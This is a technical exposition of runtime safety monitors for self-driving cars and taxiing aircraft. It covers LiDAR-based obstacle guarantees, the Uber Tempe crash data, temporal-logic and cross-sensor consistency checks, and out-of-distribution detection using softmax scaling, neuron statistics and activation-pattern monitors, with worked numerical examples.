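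v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

which is the stopping-distance formula from the earlier braking rule, solved for speed.

For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues assumed a minimum obstacle height of 0.75 metres, a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and a margin of 10 cm. These values give a maximum speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. Working backwards from this speed gives a guaranteed detection distance of only about 21 metres, although the scanner's range is 100 metres. The simulated scanner has 32 lasers spread over more than 40°, so the gaps between its beams, not its range, limit the speed.

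The delay of 0.01 seconds looks too short. In the team's measurements, the safety layer's detector took up to 0.038 seconds, and the code that compares detections and triggers braking took up to 0.01 more. A total delay of 0.048 seconds lowers the limit slightly, to 17.4 m/s. But if the brakes take half a second to act, as in the earlier examples, the limit falls to 14.4 m/s, or 52 km/h.

A wet road would have a similar effect. With the original delay and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the limit is 13 m/s, which is below the 50 km/h (about 14 m/s) of the car in the city street. Assuming poor braking at all times would make the car needlessly slow on dry roads. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a remedy for air taxis, in which the flight controller continually updates the deceleration it can achieve and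 the safety layer recalculates the speed limit from this figure. If the mission layer misses an obstacle in the landing path, the aircraft stops and hovers.

### Narrow obstacles, haze and fog

As in certified control, an obstacle must also be at least as wide as the gap between neighbouring readings. At distance D this gap is ΨDπ/180, where Ψ is the scanner's horizontal step in degrees. With the Waymo scanner's step of 0.136°, the gap is just under 18 cm at 75 metres (the paper rounds it down to 17). The simulated scanner has a step of 1°, so an obstacle 100 metres away must be at least 1.7 metres wide, about the width of a car.

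At the city car's stopping distance of 20.7 metres, a 1° step requires an obstacle to be at least 36 cm wide. An adult facing the car is wider than that, but one crossing the road is side-on and may be narrower. The Waymo scanner's finer step reduces the required width to 5 cm.

The model also assumes that every beam that hits something within range returns a measurable signal. Haze and fog weaken the beams, so the paper's rule of thumb divides the scanner's range by the increase in attenuation. The paper's attenuation figures are 0.1 in clear air, 1 in haze and 10 in dense fog, so a range of 75 metres shrinks to 7.5 metres in haze and 0.75 metres in fog.

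At these distances, the guarantee covers almost none of the road. The algorithm needs at least one return from the road in front of the obstacle, and the lowest beam of the Waymo roof scanner meets the road 6.7 metres ahead. In haze, the scanner could guarantee detection only in a strip less than a metre deep. In dense fog, its beams would not reach the road. Extra scanners mounted lower on the car could cover the nearest few metres, but the car would have to drive correspondingly slowly.

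The rule probably overstates the effect of haze. It treats attenuation by the air as the only limit on range, but a beam also weakens because its light spreads out after reflection, even in clear air. This errs on the side of safety but slows the car more than necessary.

### When the safety layer brakes

Whenever either layer updates its detections, the safety layer goes through its own list of obstacles. It skips those that the mission layer also reported accurately enough. For each remaining obstacle, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide before the car stops, and brakes if they could.

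This comparison would catch some objects detected at the wrong distance, as well as those missed completely. In the earlier example, an undersized box placed a pedestrian at 30 metres when she was 20 metres away. If the safety layer applies the 1.1-metre tolerance from the team's tests, it counts her as missed and brakes.

The safety layer doesn't intervene once the mission layer has reported the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. If the mission layer misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the mission layer detects it, the safety layer releases the brakes, because hitting the deer may be better than causing a worse collision with other vehicles, and a detector that ignores an obstacle's class can't judge which is better. Other monitors are therefore needed to catch planning errors.

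### Results on recorded and simulated roads

For a test on real data, the team randomly selected 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from self-driving cars. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled objects, a total that apparently includes the same vehicle once for each scan it appears in. After the team removed objects too close for the roof scanner to detect, 93,030 remained, of which 7,565 posed a risk of collision.

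An automatic comparison found that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of these well enough. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and found no missed obstacles. They attributed 153 to human-drawn boxes that were too large or in the wrong place, and the other ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two.

This result is encouraging, but it depends on the team's own judgement of the doubtful cases, and they did not examine the 7,402 successes in the same way. The 7,565 objects are also not independent, since many are the same vehicle a fraction of a second later. If they were independent, finding no misses would put the miss rate below about 0.04% with 95% confidence. The test also gives no false-alarm rate.

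In simulation, the mission layer was Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car approached a stationary vehicle at initial speeds of 5 to 40 m/s and from initial distances of 10 to 100 metres. The team deleted the stationary vehicle from the mission layer's output and compared the results with those of a car that braked from the first moment. The 2,400 runs included a set with only the mission layer.

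At initial speeds below the calculated limit of 17.71 m/s, the safety layer did as well as immediate braking, though neither could prevent a crash at 15 m/s and 10 metres with this braking rate. Above the limit, the safety layer had more collisions than immediate braking. The tested speeds nearest the limit were 15 and 20 m/s, so the results are consistent with it but don't confirm it precisely.

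Some of the safe stops above the limit were partly due to false alarms. The safety layer braked for obstacles that did not exist, which left the car more room to stop for the real one.

In another run, without deleted detections, the car passed a vehicle in the next lane. The safety layer caused some extra braking, partly because of brief false detections, but hardly affected the speed. This was a single scenario that began at 1 m/s. False alarms could be much more troublesome at higher speeds, because the safety layer will brake for a false detection directly ahead when a correct mission layer reports no matching object.

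### Tolerance is what gives way

Jackson and colleagues doubted that a monitor with its own simplified perception could be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once. Perception Simplex is consistent with that doubt because it mainly gives up tolerance. Like certified control, it brakes even for a paper bag, and it can respond only by limiting speed or stopping fully. Snow or dust can also look like an obstacle, and the team leaves bad weather largely to future work.

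The detector's sensitivity is also narrower than Jackson's group had in mind. The theorem guarantees detection only for sufficiently large obstacles in suitable atmospheric conditions, and the guarantee of stopping in time applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

Perception Simplex meets the demand for verifiability better than it meets the other demands, but the theorem covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. The safety layer also uses the algorithm's other steps, which filter out noise and group points into objects to reduce false alarms. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss, for example, smooth the slopes in each column before comparing them. Smoothing flattens the sudden jumps that the theorem relies on, so someone would have to check that the filter never hides an obstacle. The proof also applies to the algorithm on paper, so it doesn't verify the program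 that runs in the car.

*HALO* (2025), which describes a safety architecture for racing cars, shows how the same conflict arises when engineers combine detectors. The car merges LiDAR clustering, a neural network and radar into one estimate. If the detection threshold is too low, the car may swerve to avoid a false obstacle that appears for a fraction of a second. An intermediate threshold makes both false detections and missed objects rarer, but either can still occur. Perception Simplex keeps its simple detector separate, so the neural network cannot override its detections, whether they are correct or false.

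### Using the network's lane lines

*Synergistic Simplex*, by largely the same group, tries to regain some tolerance by letting the safety layer use the lane lines the network detects. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles beyond the next lane.

The group tested this in the Carla simulator with an obstacle in the next lane that the mission layer had missed. Without a safety layer, the car finished all ten runs. With Perception Simplex it finished one, because the safety layer usually braked to a standstill, which ended the run. With Perception Simplex and lane lines it finished seven. No version hit the obstacle. The original car had passed a vehicle in the next lane with little trouble, but in that test the mission layer could report the vehicle too. Most of the unnecessary stops should therefore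 occur when the network misses something harmless or the safety layer detects an obstacle that isn't there.

Perception Simplex allows the safety layer to use a network's output only if the function that produces it neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. This rules out a step that prepares images for the obstacle detector, because a single fault there could disable both the detector and its monitor.

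The paper compares the designs when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so when nothing guards against it, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of unsafe driving is then

- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the lane lines added, and
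- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no safety layer.

If all three probabilities are one half, the results are 50%, 62.5% and 75%. The group argues that a car with wrong lane lines is unsafe anyway, like a car with failed brakes. That is reasonable for large errors. But the lane detector is now part of the trusted base, and a small error that would only make the car drive slightly off-centre could also lead the system to assign a pedestrian to the wrong lane. The safety layer would then release the accelerator instead of braking.

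The rule about borrowed functions also concerns how data flow through the software, which is weak evidence of how often two functions fail together. In the test, the same end-to-end driving network produced both the lane lines and the obstacle detections. Glare that hides a pedestrian can also hide the lane markings beside her, so both functions may fail together more often than their separate error rates suggest.

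The safety layer can also send the obstacle's position to the mission layer, which can then plan a way around it. The group tested this in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

Both proofs assume stationary obstacles, so neither version guarantees safety for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The group points out that the guarantee also holds for vehicles moving away, which makes the design suitable for highways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. The group calls people and vehicles that cross the car's path "an open problem requiring separate treatment".

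## Checking outputs against time, physics and other sensors

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Perception Simplex gives no guarantee for someone who crosses the car's path, as she did. But the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its software kept changing its classification of her. A monitor can look for such contradictions without knowing the right answer, by comparing an output with earlier outputs, with the ways objects can physically move, or with the output of another sensor.

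### What the Tempe car's software recorded

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from LiDAR) | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
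| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The class "other" meant an unknown object. The software normally predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the woman's previous positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay put or travel along the next lane, while she was walking towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

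The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s. At the software's braking limit of 7 m/s², the car needed about 27 metres to stop, even if it braked immediately, but only about 22 metres remained.

A simple rule could have raised an alarm much earlier. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a perception module must classify each new object within one second and then keep that class until the object disappears. If "other" counts as a class, the module broke this rule 5.2 seconds before impact, or at 4.2 seconds, when "other" became "vehicle", if changes during the first second are allowed. The car was then about 80 metres away. With half a second's delay and braking of 7 m/s², it could have stopped in 39 metres.

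But the rule works only if the monitor treats the "vehicle" and the "other" as the same object. If the software also gives the woman a new identification number with each new class, the monitor registers one object disappearing and another appearing, which doesn't break the rule. The monitor would have to match objects by position or use a second rule against sudden disappearances.

The rule also fails on ordinary drives. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show six consecutive images from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, in which a detector labels someone a cyclist and then, in the third image, a pedestrian. A car that braked hard at every such change would be unusable. They suggest a weaker rule, such as requiring the right class in at least four of every five images.

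Once developers know about a particular inconsistency, repairing the module may be better than monitoring it. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross between crosswalks. The NTSB describes a simulation by Uber in which the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the crash.

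### Temporal logic for lists of objects

Conventional monitors use temporal logic that works with a fixed set of signals, such as speed and distance, but a detector produces a list of objects whose length changes from image to image. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) can refer to every object in such a list, with its class and confidence score, and compare it with the same object in a later image. The objects are identified by numbers from a tracker, a program that matches detections across images.

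The project page *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* gives an example for cyclists. Adapted to pedestrians, and in slightly simplified notation, it becomes

G ∀id [ (C(id, t) = pedestrian ∧ P(id, t) > 0.7) ⇒ (C(id, t + k) = pedestrian ∧ P(id, t + k) > 0.6 for k = 1, …, 5) ].

Here C is the object's class, P is its confidence score and t is the number of the current image. Whenever the detector reports a pedestrian with a score above 0.7, it must report the same pedestrian with a score above 0.6 in each of the next five images. The second threshold is lower so that a small dip in the score does not break the rule. The formula does not require ground truth.

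Suppose the detector produces these scores for three real pedestrians and a ghost:

| Image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 | missing | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Pedestrian B | 0.65 | missing | 0.68 | missing | missing | 0.69 |
| Pedestrian C | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Ghost | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

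Pedestrian A's score of 0.82 in image 0 means that the detector must keep reporting her until image 5. Her score of 0.66 in image 2 is high enough, but the detector doesn't report her in image 3, which breaks the rule, so the monitor can raise an alarm at once. Pedestrian B never scores above 0.7, so the rule never applies to her, even though the detector loses her in half of the images. The rule doesn't apply to pedestrian C either, because the detector never reports C. The ghost satisfies the rule, so the monitor raises no alarm for it.

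Even so, the University of Southern California's Viterbi School of Engineering reports that researchers used the logic TQTL to find real faults in two popular detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO, on videos of driving scenes. Most violations involved objects the detector missed or misclassified. In one, the detector mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian because the bicycle's tyre, seen from behind, looked like a thin vertical line.

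TQTL can't express how objects are arranged in space. Spatial extensions treat each box as a region with an area and an overlap with other regions, which makes simple physical checks possible. For instance, an object should not "teleport" between images, and every three-dimensional box should contain at least one LiDAR point. The second check would expose a ghost in empty space. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied such rules to recorded data and found inconsistencies even in the labels of public data sets. Their algorithm runs after the drive, because evaluating arbitrary formulas in their logic can take too long. (Kapoor and colleagues instead apply temporal logic to a network's learned representations.)

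### PerceMon

Some of these rules take little enough computation to check while the car is driving. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) present a tool that checks rules in Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic, a spatial extension of TQTL. The tool stores only as many past and future images as the rule requires. They connected it to the Carla simulator, the YOLO detector and a tracker, and tried two scenarios, one in which a cyclist crosses a badly lit road after sunset and one in which a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road.

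Their first rule requires any object that scores above 0.8 and is well inside the current image to have scored above 0.7 in the previous image. Because the rule uses only the current and previous images, the monitor never has to wait for future ones. But the rule can catch a flickering detection only when the object is detected again, so it raises no alarm if the detector loses a pedestrian for good. It also raises a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector correctly reports her for the first time.

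The second rule requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous image by at least 30%. This threshold has to suit the camera. Suppose a person's box spans half a metre and the camera takes ten images a second. Someone crossing the road at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm between images, which leaves an overlap of 72%. Someone running across at 4 m/s moves 40 cm, which leaves only 20%. The monitor would raise an alarm although both boxes are correct.

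The printed formula for the second rule is weaker than its description. It requires the previous image to contain some object for which "if this is the same object, then the boxes overlap" is true. That statement is automatically true of any different object, so when the previous image contains two objects, the formula holds wherever the boxes are. Replacing "if … then" with "and" would fix it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the average time needed to evaluate each rule on a new image:

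| Average number of objects | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

Doubling the number of objects from five to ten multiplied the times by about 39 and 27. In theory, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of objects that a formula refers to at once. With ten objects in view, a rule about pairs has up to 100 combinations to check, and a rule about triples has 1,000. Even so, 0.63 milliseconds is less than 1% of the 100 milliseconds between images at ten per second. The measurements stop at ten objects, so a crowded junction could take longer. They also cover only computation time, not how many perception errors the rules caught or how many false alarms they caused.

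### Which module is wrong?

If the camera reports a pedestrian and the LiDAR detector doesn't, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) address this problem with a method computer scientists developed in the 1960s to find faulty processors. They draw each module as a node and each test that compares two modules as an edge between them, and they call the pattern of passed and failed tests a syndrome.

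A perception system might have camera, LiDAR and radar detectors, with a test that compares each pair. Suppose a pedestrian is in view of all three.

| What happens | Camera and LiDAR | Camera and radar | LiDAR and radar | Explanation with fewest faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the camera misses her | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera is faulty |
| Camera and LiDAR both miss her | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar is faulty |
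| All three miss her | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |

When only one module fails, the monitor identifies it correctly. But if the camera and LiDAR detectors both miss a person whom the radar detects, they agree with each other, and the test results look the same as if the radar had reported a ghost object. A system that discards the outvoted module would then lose the only correct report. A system that brakes whenever any test fails would still stop for the person, but it would also stop for every ghost.

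In general, to identify any t faulty modules, a system needs at least 2t + 1 modules, and at least t others must test each one. Identifying two faults therefore takes at least five modules. But if five modules form a ring in which each tests only the next, the monitor can identify just one fault. The tests must also meet a condition on how they connect groups of modules. The guarantee holds only if no more than t modules are faulty, which the test results can't establish.

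### Eighteen tests and a deer

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, applied a more detailed version to a newer release of the Apollo driving software in a simulator. They compared four lists of obstacles, from the camera, the LiDAR, the radar and the step that fuses all three. For each of the six pairs of lists, separate tests check that the lists contain the same number of obstacles, that matching obstacles are less than 2.5 metres apart, and that their classes agree. The position test would catch the undersized box that placed a pedestrian 10 metres too far away, if another sensor located her correctly.

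The number of faults that this system can identify with certainty depends heavily on how reliable the tests are:

- If a test fails whenever at least one of the things it checks is wrong, the system can identify up to five faults.
- If a test may also pass when everything it checks is wrong, the number drops to three.
- If a test may pass whenever anything is wrong, the number is zero.

The last assumption is the easiest to satisfy in practice. The team used it for their own deterministic method, so that method had no guarantee in the experiments.

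The team collected 1,650 sets of test results from scenarios that included a hidden pedestrian, an overturned truck and two turkeys in the road, and kept 165 of them for the final evaluation. The most accurate method overall was a probabilistic model that learns from labelled data how often each test is wrong. It correctly classified 93.3% of the possible faults as present or absent. But most possible faults are absent at any given moment, so a high figure is easy to reach. In one of the more demanding comparisons, 85% of the faults the model reported were real, and it found only 67% of the faults that occurred.

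A simpler method, which raised an alarm as soon as one test failed, was better at detecting whether anything was wrong. It was right 89% of the time, against 77% for the probabilistic model, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. Both methods took less than a millisecond. The simpler method seems preferable for a monitor that can only respond by braking. Knowing which module failed is more useful to engineers who want to repair it.

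Antonante and colleagues also tried a new scenario, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer while the camera detector missed it, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 m/s, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop, but the monitor only diagnoses faults and does not brake. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's. The camera and LiDAR detectors both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped. It resumed when the radar picked up the deer again.

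The monitor gave an impressively early warning and raised no false alarms in ten repetitions at different times of day and in different weather. But if the deer had first appeared in the area that only the camera and LiDAR covered, the monitor would have given no warning until the radar detected it. The team suggests that a test could keep a record of the deer after it leaves the radar's view, since the deer is unlikely to have vanished. This would help only with objects that some sensor had already detected.

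### The Connected Dependability Cage

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany have tried cross-checking on a real car. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with two monitors. The Function Monitor compares the outputs of several neural networks, and the Anomaly Monitor checks for camera images unlike the training data.

To avoid alarms about irrelevant objects, the Function Monitor considers only a Safe Zone around the car, which it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. Within this zone, it compares the class, distance and size of each reported object. A majority of the networks must confirm an object. If one network's output differs from the rest, the system excludes that output from the combined result and records the data for later training.

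The team equipped a Volkswagen ID.3 with a camera network and a LiDAR network and drove it in a parking lot. They put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network reported a truck, while the LiDAR network found only scattered points and reported no vehicle. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor triggered an emergency stop, which was sensible because the box was a real obstacle.

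When two networks disagree, however, neither has a majority. Under the 2t + 1 rule, identifying even one fault takes three modules. The test therefore shows that the monitor can detect a disagreement on a real car, but not that it can choose the right network and keep driving.

In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped. After the team retrained the network on the recorded images, the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no flag. After that, the safety of a person lying in the road depends on the retrained network and the rest of the driving software.

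Aslam and colleagues call the evaluation qualitative, and they report no error rates. The design switches to a conventional LiDAR detector when the Anomaly Monitor raises a flag, but they have not yet tested the switch. They plan to measure the system's performance on public roads.

### Errors that agree

All these checks catch only errors that cause contradictions. Although a correct list of objects should mostly be consistent, a wrong one can be too. If the Tempe car had classified the woman as a vehicle throughout, the rule against changing classes would have raised no alarm.

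Different sensors help because they fail in different ways. Darkness, for example, affects a camera much more than a radar. But detectors that use different sensors can still make the same error. The camera and LiDAR detectors that missed the deer were both neural networks, and a likely reason is that their training data contained few deer. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers trained on similar data that assign the same wrong label, an error that comparing them cannot reveal.

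Dark clothing at night can make two detectors miss the same pedestrian at once, and it can also make one detector miss her in image after image. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in any single image. If its errors were independent over time, it would miss the same person five times in a row once in 100,000 cases. If her dark coat causes the misses, the chance of five in a row could be close to 10%.

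Correct outputs can break the rules too. A pedestrian may disappear behind a van, or get on a bicycle and become a cyclist. Engineers can add exceptions for these cases, but each exception also lets some real errors pass. For example, a monitor that allows a pedestrian to disappear next to a parked van will also miss the error when the detector loses someone standing in front of the van.

### The price of another image

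Waiting for several suspicious images in a row can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a detector misses a visible pedestrian in 2% of images, independently each time, and takes ten images a second. A monitor that reacts to a single missing detection raises a false alarm about every five seconds. Waiting for two in a row reduces this to about one every four minutes, and waiting for three reduces it to about one every three and a half hours. Real errors cluster, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

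At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 metres for each extra image the monitor waits for. If an object is at the 43.3-metre stopping distance from the Simplex example and the monitor waits for one more image, the car hits the object at 4.9 m/s. If the monitor waits for five, the car hits the object at 11 m/s, about 39 km/h. A monitor can avoid this only by starting to check earlier, when the object is further away and usually harder to detect.

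Uber's software included a much longer wait. Because the company was worried about false alarms, the car suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. According to the NTSB, the car then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, the car travelled almost 19 metres during that second, and it hit the woman at 39 mph (17.4 m/s). If it had braked at its limit of 7 m/s² from the start of that second, the impact speed would have been about 8 m/s, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. Uber later removed the wait and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, a speed at which a car travels 11 metres in a second.

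## Checking whether an input resembles the training data

In the Volkswagen test, the car stopped for a person lying in the road because a monitor flagged the camera image as unlike the training data. This kind of monitor doesn't need a second sensor or a series of images. It can also raise an alarm when the detector reports nothing, because it can examine the image itself or the network's internal values instead of the list of objects. However, it can raise false alarms and miss errors, because networks interpret some unfamiliar images correctly and misinterpret some familiar ones.

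### Clothes that pass for digits

Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network gave some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

A digit classifier with a softmax output can assign a high probability to an image that isn't a digit, because its ten probabilities must add up to one and there is no option for "not a digit". If the raw score for an 8 exceeds each of the other nine by 6, the probability of an 8 is 1/(1 + 9e⁻⁶), or about 0.98. A handbag with an outline vaguely like an 8 could produce that gap.

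Temperature scaling divides every raw number by a constant T, larger than 1, before applying softmax. With raw numbers x₁ to x₁₀, the probability of digit i becomes the following, where T = 1 would give plain softmax:

exp(xᵢ/T) / (exp(x₁/T) + … + exp(x₁₀/T)).

Suppose the top digit's score is 6 above every other digit's for the handbag and 12 above for a real 8. Plain softmax gives probabilities of 0.98 and 0.9999, so both look nearly certain. With a temperature of T = 3, they become 0.45 and 0.86, and a cut-off of 0.6 separates them. Cheng and colleagues used this temperature and cut-off to reject much of the clothing while still accepting most digits.

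A cut-off of 0.99 on the original probabilities would also have separated these two images. Scaling helps more when the lower-ranked digits differ, because plain softmax depends mostly on the top two raw numbers, while a higher temperature gives the others more weight. ODIN, a method by Liang, Li and Srikant, uses scaling and also changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the top score, on the theory that the score rises more for familiar images.

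Someone still has to choose the temperature and the cut-off, and the choice depends on which unfamiliar images they have. Cheng and colleagues admit that clothing was their only example of unfamiliar images. Values that work for rejecting pictures of handbags may not work for rejecting pictures of a road taken through a dirty lens.

### Distances between neuron values

Other monitors check the values of the network's neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and, in a common design called ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. Engineers can run the training images through the trained network and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's values. For a neuron's new value v, the monitor computes z = (v − μ)/σ and raises an alarm if z is below −3 or above 3. If the neuron's values follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 99.7%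 of those from familiar inputs pass.

This method examines each neuron separately and can miss an odd combination. Suppose two neurons have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A new image gives the values 2 and −2. Each is within its limits, although the two neurons almost never move in opposite directions. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

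D = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)).

Here v and μ are lists with one entry per neuron, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how strongly the neurons vary together. The distance is 2.1 for the values 2 and 2, and 8.9 for 2 and −2. With two Gaussian neurons, a limit of 3.4 would accept 99.7% of familiar images and reject the values 2 and −2.

However, neuron values may not be Gaussian, so Cheng and colleagues suggest using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. But it guarantees only that at least 89% of a neuron's values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Guaranteeing 99.7% would require a limit of about 18 standard deviations, and a monitor that loose would hardly ever raise an alarm.

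### On-off patterns and boxes

A monitor can avoid assumptions about the distribution by storing neuron activation patterns from training. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which neurons in a layer are on (above zero) and which are off for each training image. With six neurons, a pattern might be 110010. During operation, the monitor compares each new image's pattern with the stored ones and raises an alarm if none is similar.

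The monitor measures similarity by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. With a margin of one, the pattern 110110 passes because it differs from the stored pattern 110010 only in the fourth position. A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, and with a margin of two, each stored pattern covers 821 of them. A wider margin causes fewer false alarms but lets more strange images through. With a suitable margin, the monitor flagged a significant share of the misclassified test images and few of the others. Lookup is fast because the monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact structure whose lookup time grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

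On-off patterns don't record how strongly a neuron is activated, so values of 0.1 and 50 both count as on. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) therefore uses two bits per neuron, which distinguish four intervals. With this encoding, Hamming distance no longer reliably reflects how much activations differ. If the intervals from low to high are 00, 01, 10 and 11, a small step from 01 to 10 changes two bits, while a bigger jump from 00 to 10 changes only one.

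A box monitor records the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training images, adds a small margin, and raises an alarm when any neuron leaves its range. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the training images form two clusters:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry roads | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Wet roads | 7 to 9 | 6 to 8 |
| One box around everything | 1 to 9 | 1 to 8 |

A new image gives 5 and 5, which lies between the clusters. With a single box, the monitor accepts it, although no training image came close. With a separate box for each cluster, the monitor rejects it. The single box has an area of 56 and the two smaller ones cover 6 in total, so almost 90% of the single box lies outside the two smaller ones. Engineers can divide the data further, but if every training image had its own tiny box, the monitor would reject nearly every new image.

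Monitoring many neurons also causes false alarms. If a layer has 100 neurons and each leaves its range for one familiar image in 1,000, independently of the others, the monitor rejects 9.5% of familiar images. Some monitors therefore tolerate a few violations per image. Tolerating two would reduce the rejection rate to about 0.015%, though the gain would be smaller because real neurons are not independent.

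### A proof about the later layers

Box monitors can also help engineers prove properties of a network. Proving a property of a large network for every possible image is usually too hard, and most combinations of pixels are noise that no camera will ever record. With a box monitor at an intermediate layer, engineers can leave the pixels and the earlier layers out of the proof. They give a solver the box and a list of unsafe outputs, and the solver searches for neuron values inside the box that would make the later layers produce one of those outputs. If the solver proves that none exist, no image that passes the monitor can lead to an unsafe output.

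Tighter boxes make it possible to prove more. Suppose the later layers turn the two neuron values into a steering angle of 3(v₁ − v₂) degrees, and the engineers want to rule out angles above 10° in either direction. The angle runs from −6° to 3° in the dry-road box and from −3° to 9° in the wet-road box, so the proof succeeds. In the single large box it runs from −21° to 24°, so the proof fails.

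The proof doesn't cover images that the monitor rejects, so the system still needs a fallback for them. More seriously, nobody has analysed the layers that turn pixels into v₁ and v₂. A photograph of a sharp bend might give the values 1.5 and 1.5, which lie in the dry-road box. The car would then drive straight on, and its steering angle of 0° would still satisfy the proved property.

Engineers might prove that a pedestrian detector never reports a distance outside some range. But they cannot prove that it reports every pedestrian, because that depends on what is in the street, and the proof starts from neuron values.

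### Learning when a taxiing aircraft will stray

Engineers can also train a monitor on the failures of the whole system. The best-studied example uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network. Like the taxiing network that He and colleagues monitored, TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from camera images. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

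Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested a system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a neural network's estimate of its position. They ran it in a flight simulator with VerifAI, a toolkit that varies conditions such as cloud and time of day and searches for failures. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in ten seconds, then stay there until the 30-second run ended. It met this requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the team reran failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, the aircraft always met the requirement, so the controller was not at fault.

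Some failures had obvious causes, such as dim early-morning light and an intersection with another runway that hid the markings. Others occurred on clear afternoons. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image at those times. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) used the same toolkit to train a monitor that predicts such failures. Its inputs are the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position, not the camera images. The team labelled each moment in 500 simulated runs by whether the aircraft stayed near the centreline shortly afterwards. They then trained a decision tree, a series of simple tests that people can read, and weighted it towards false alarms over missed failures.

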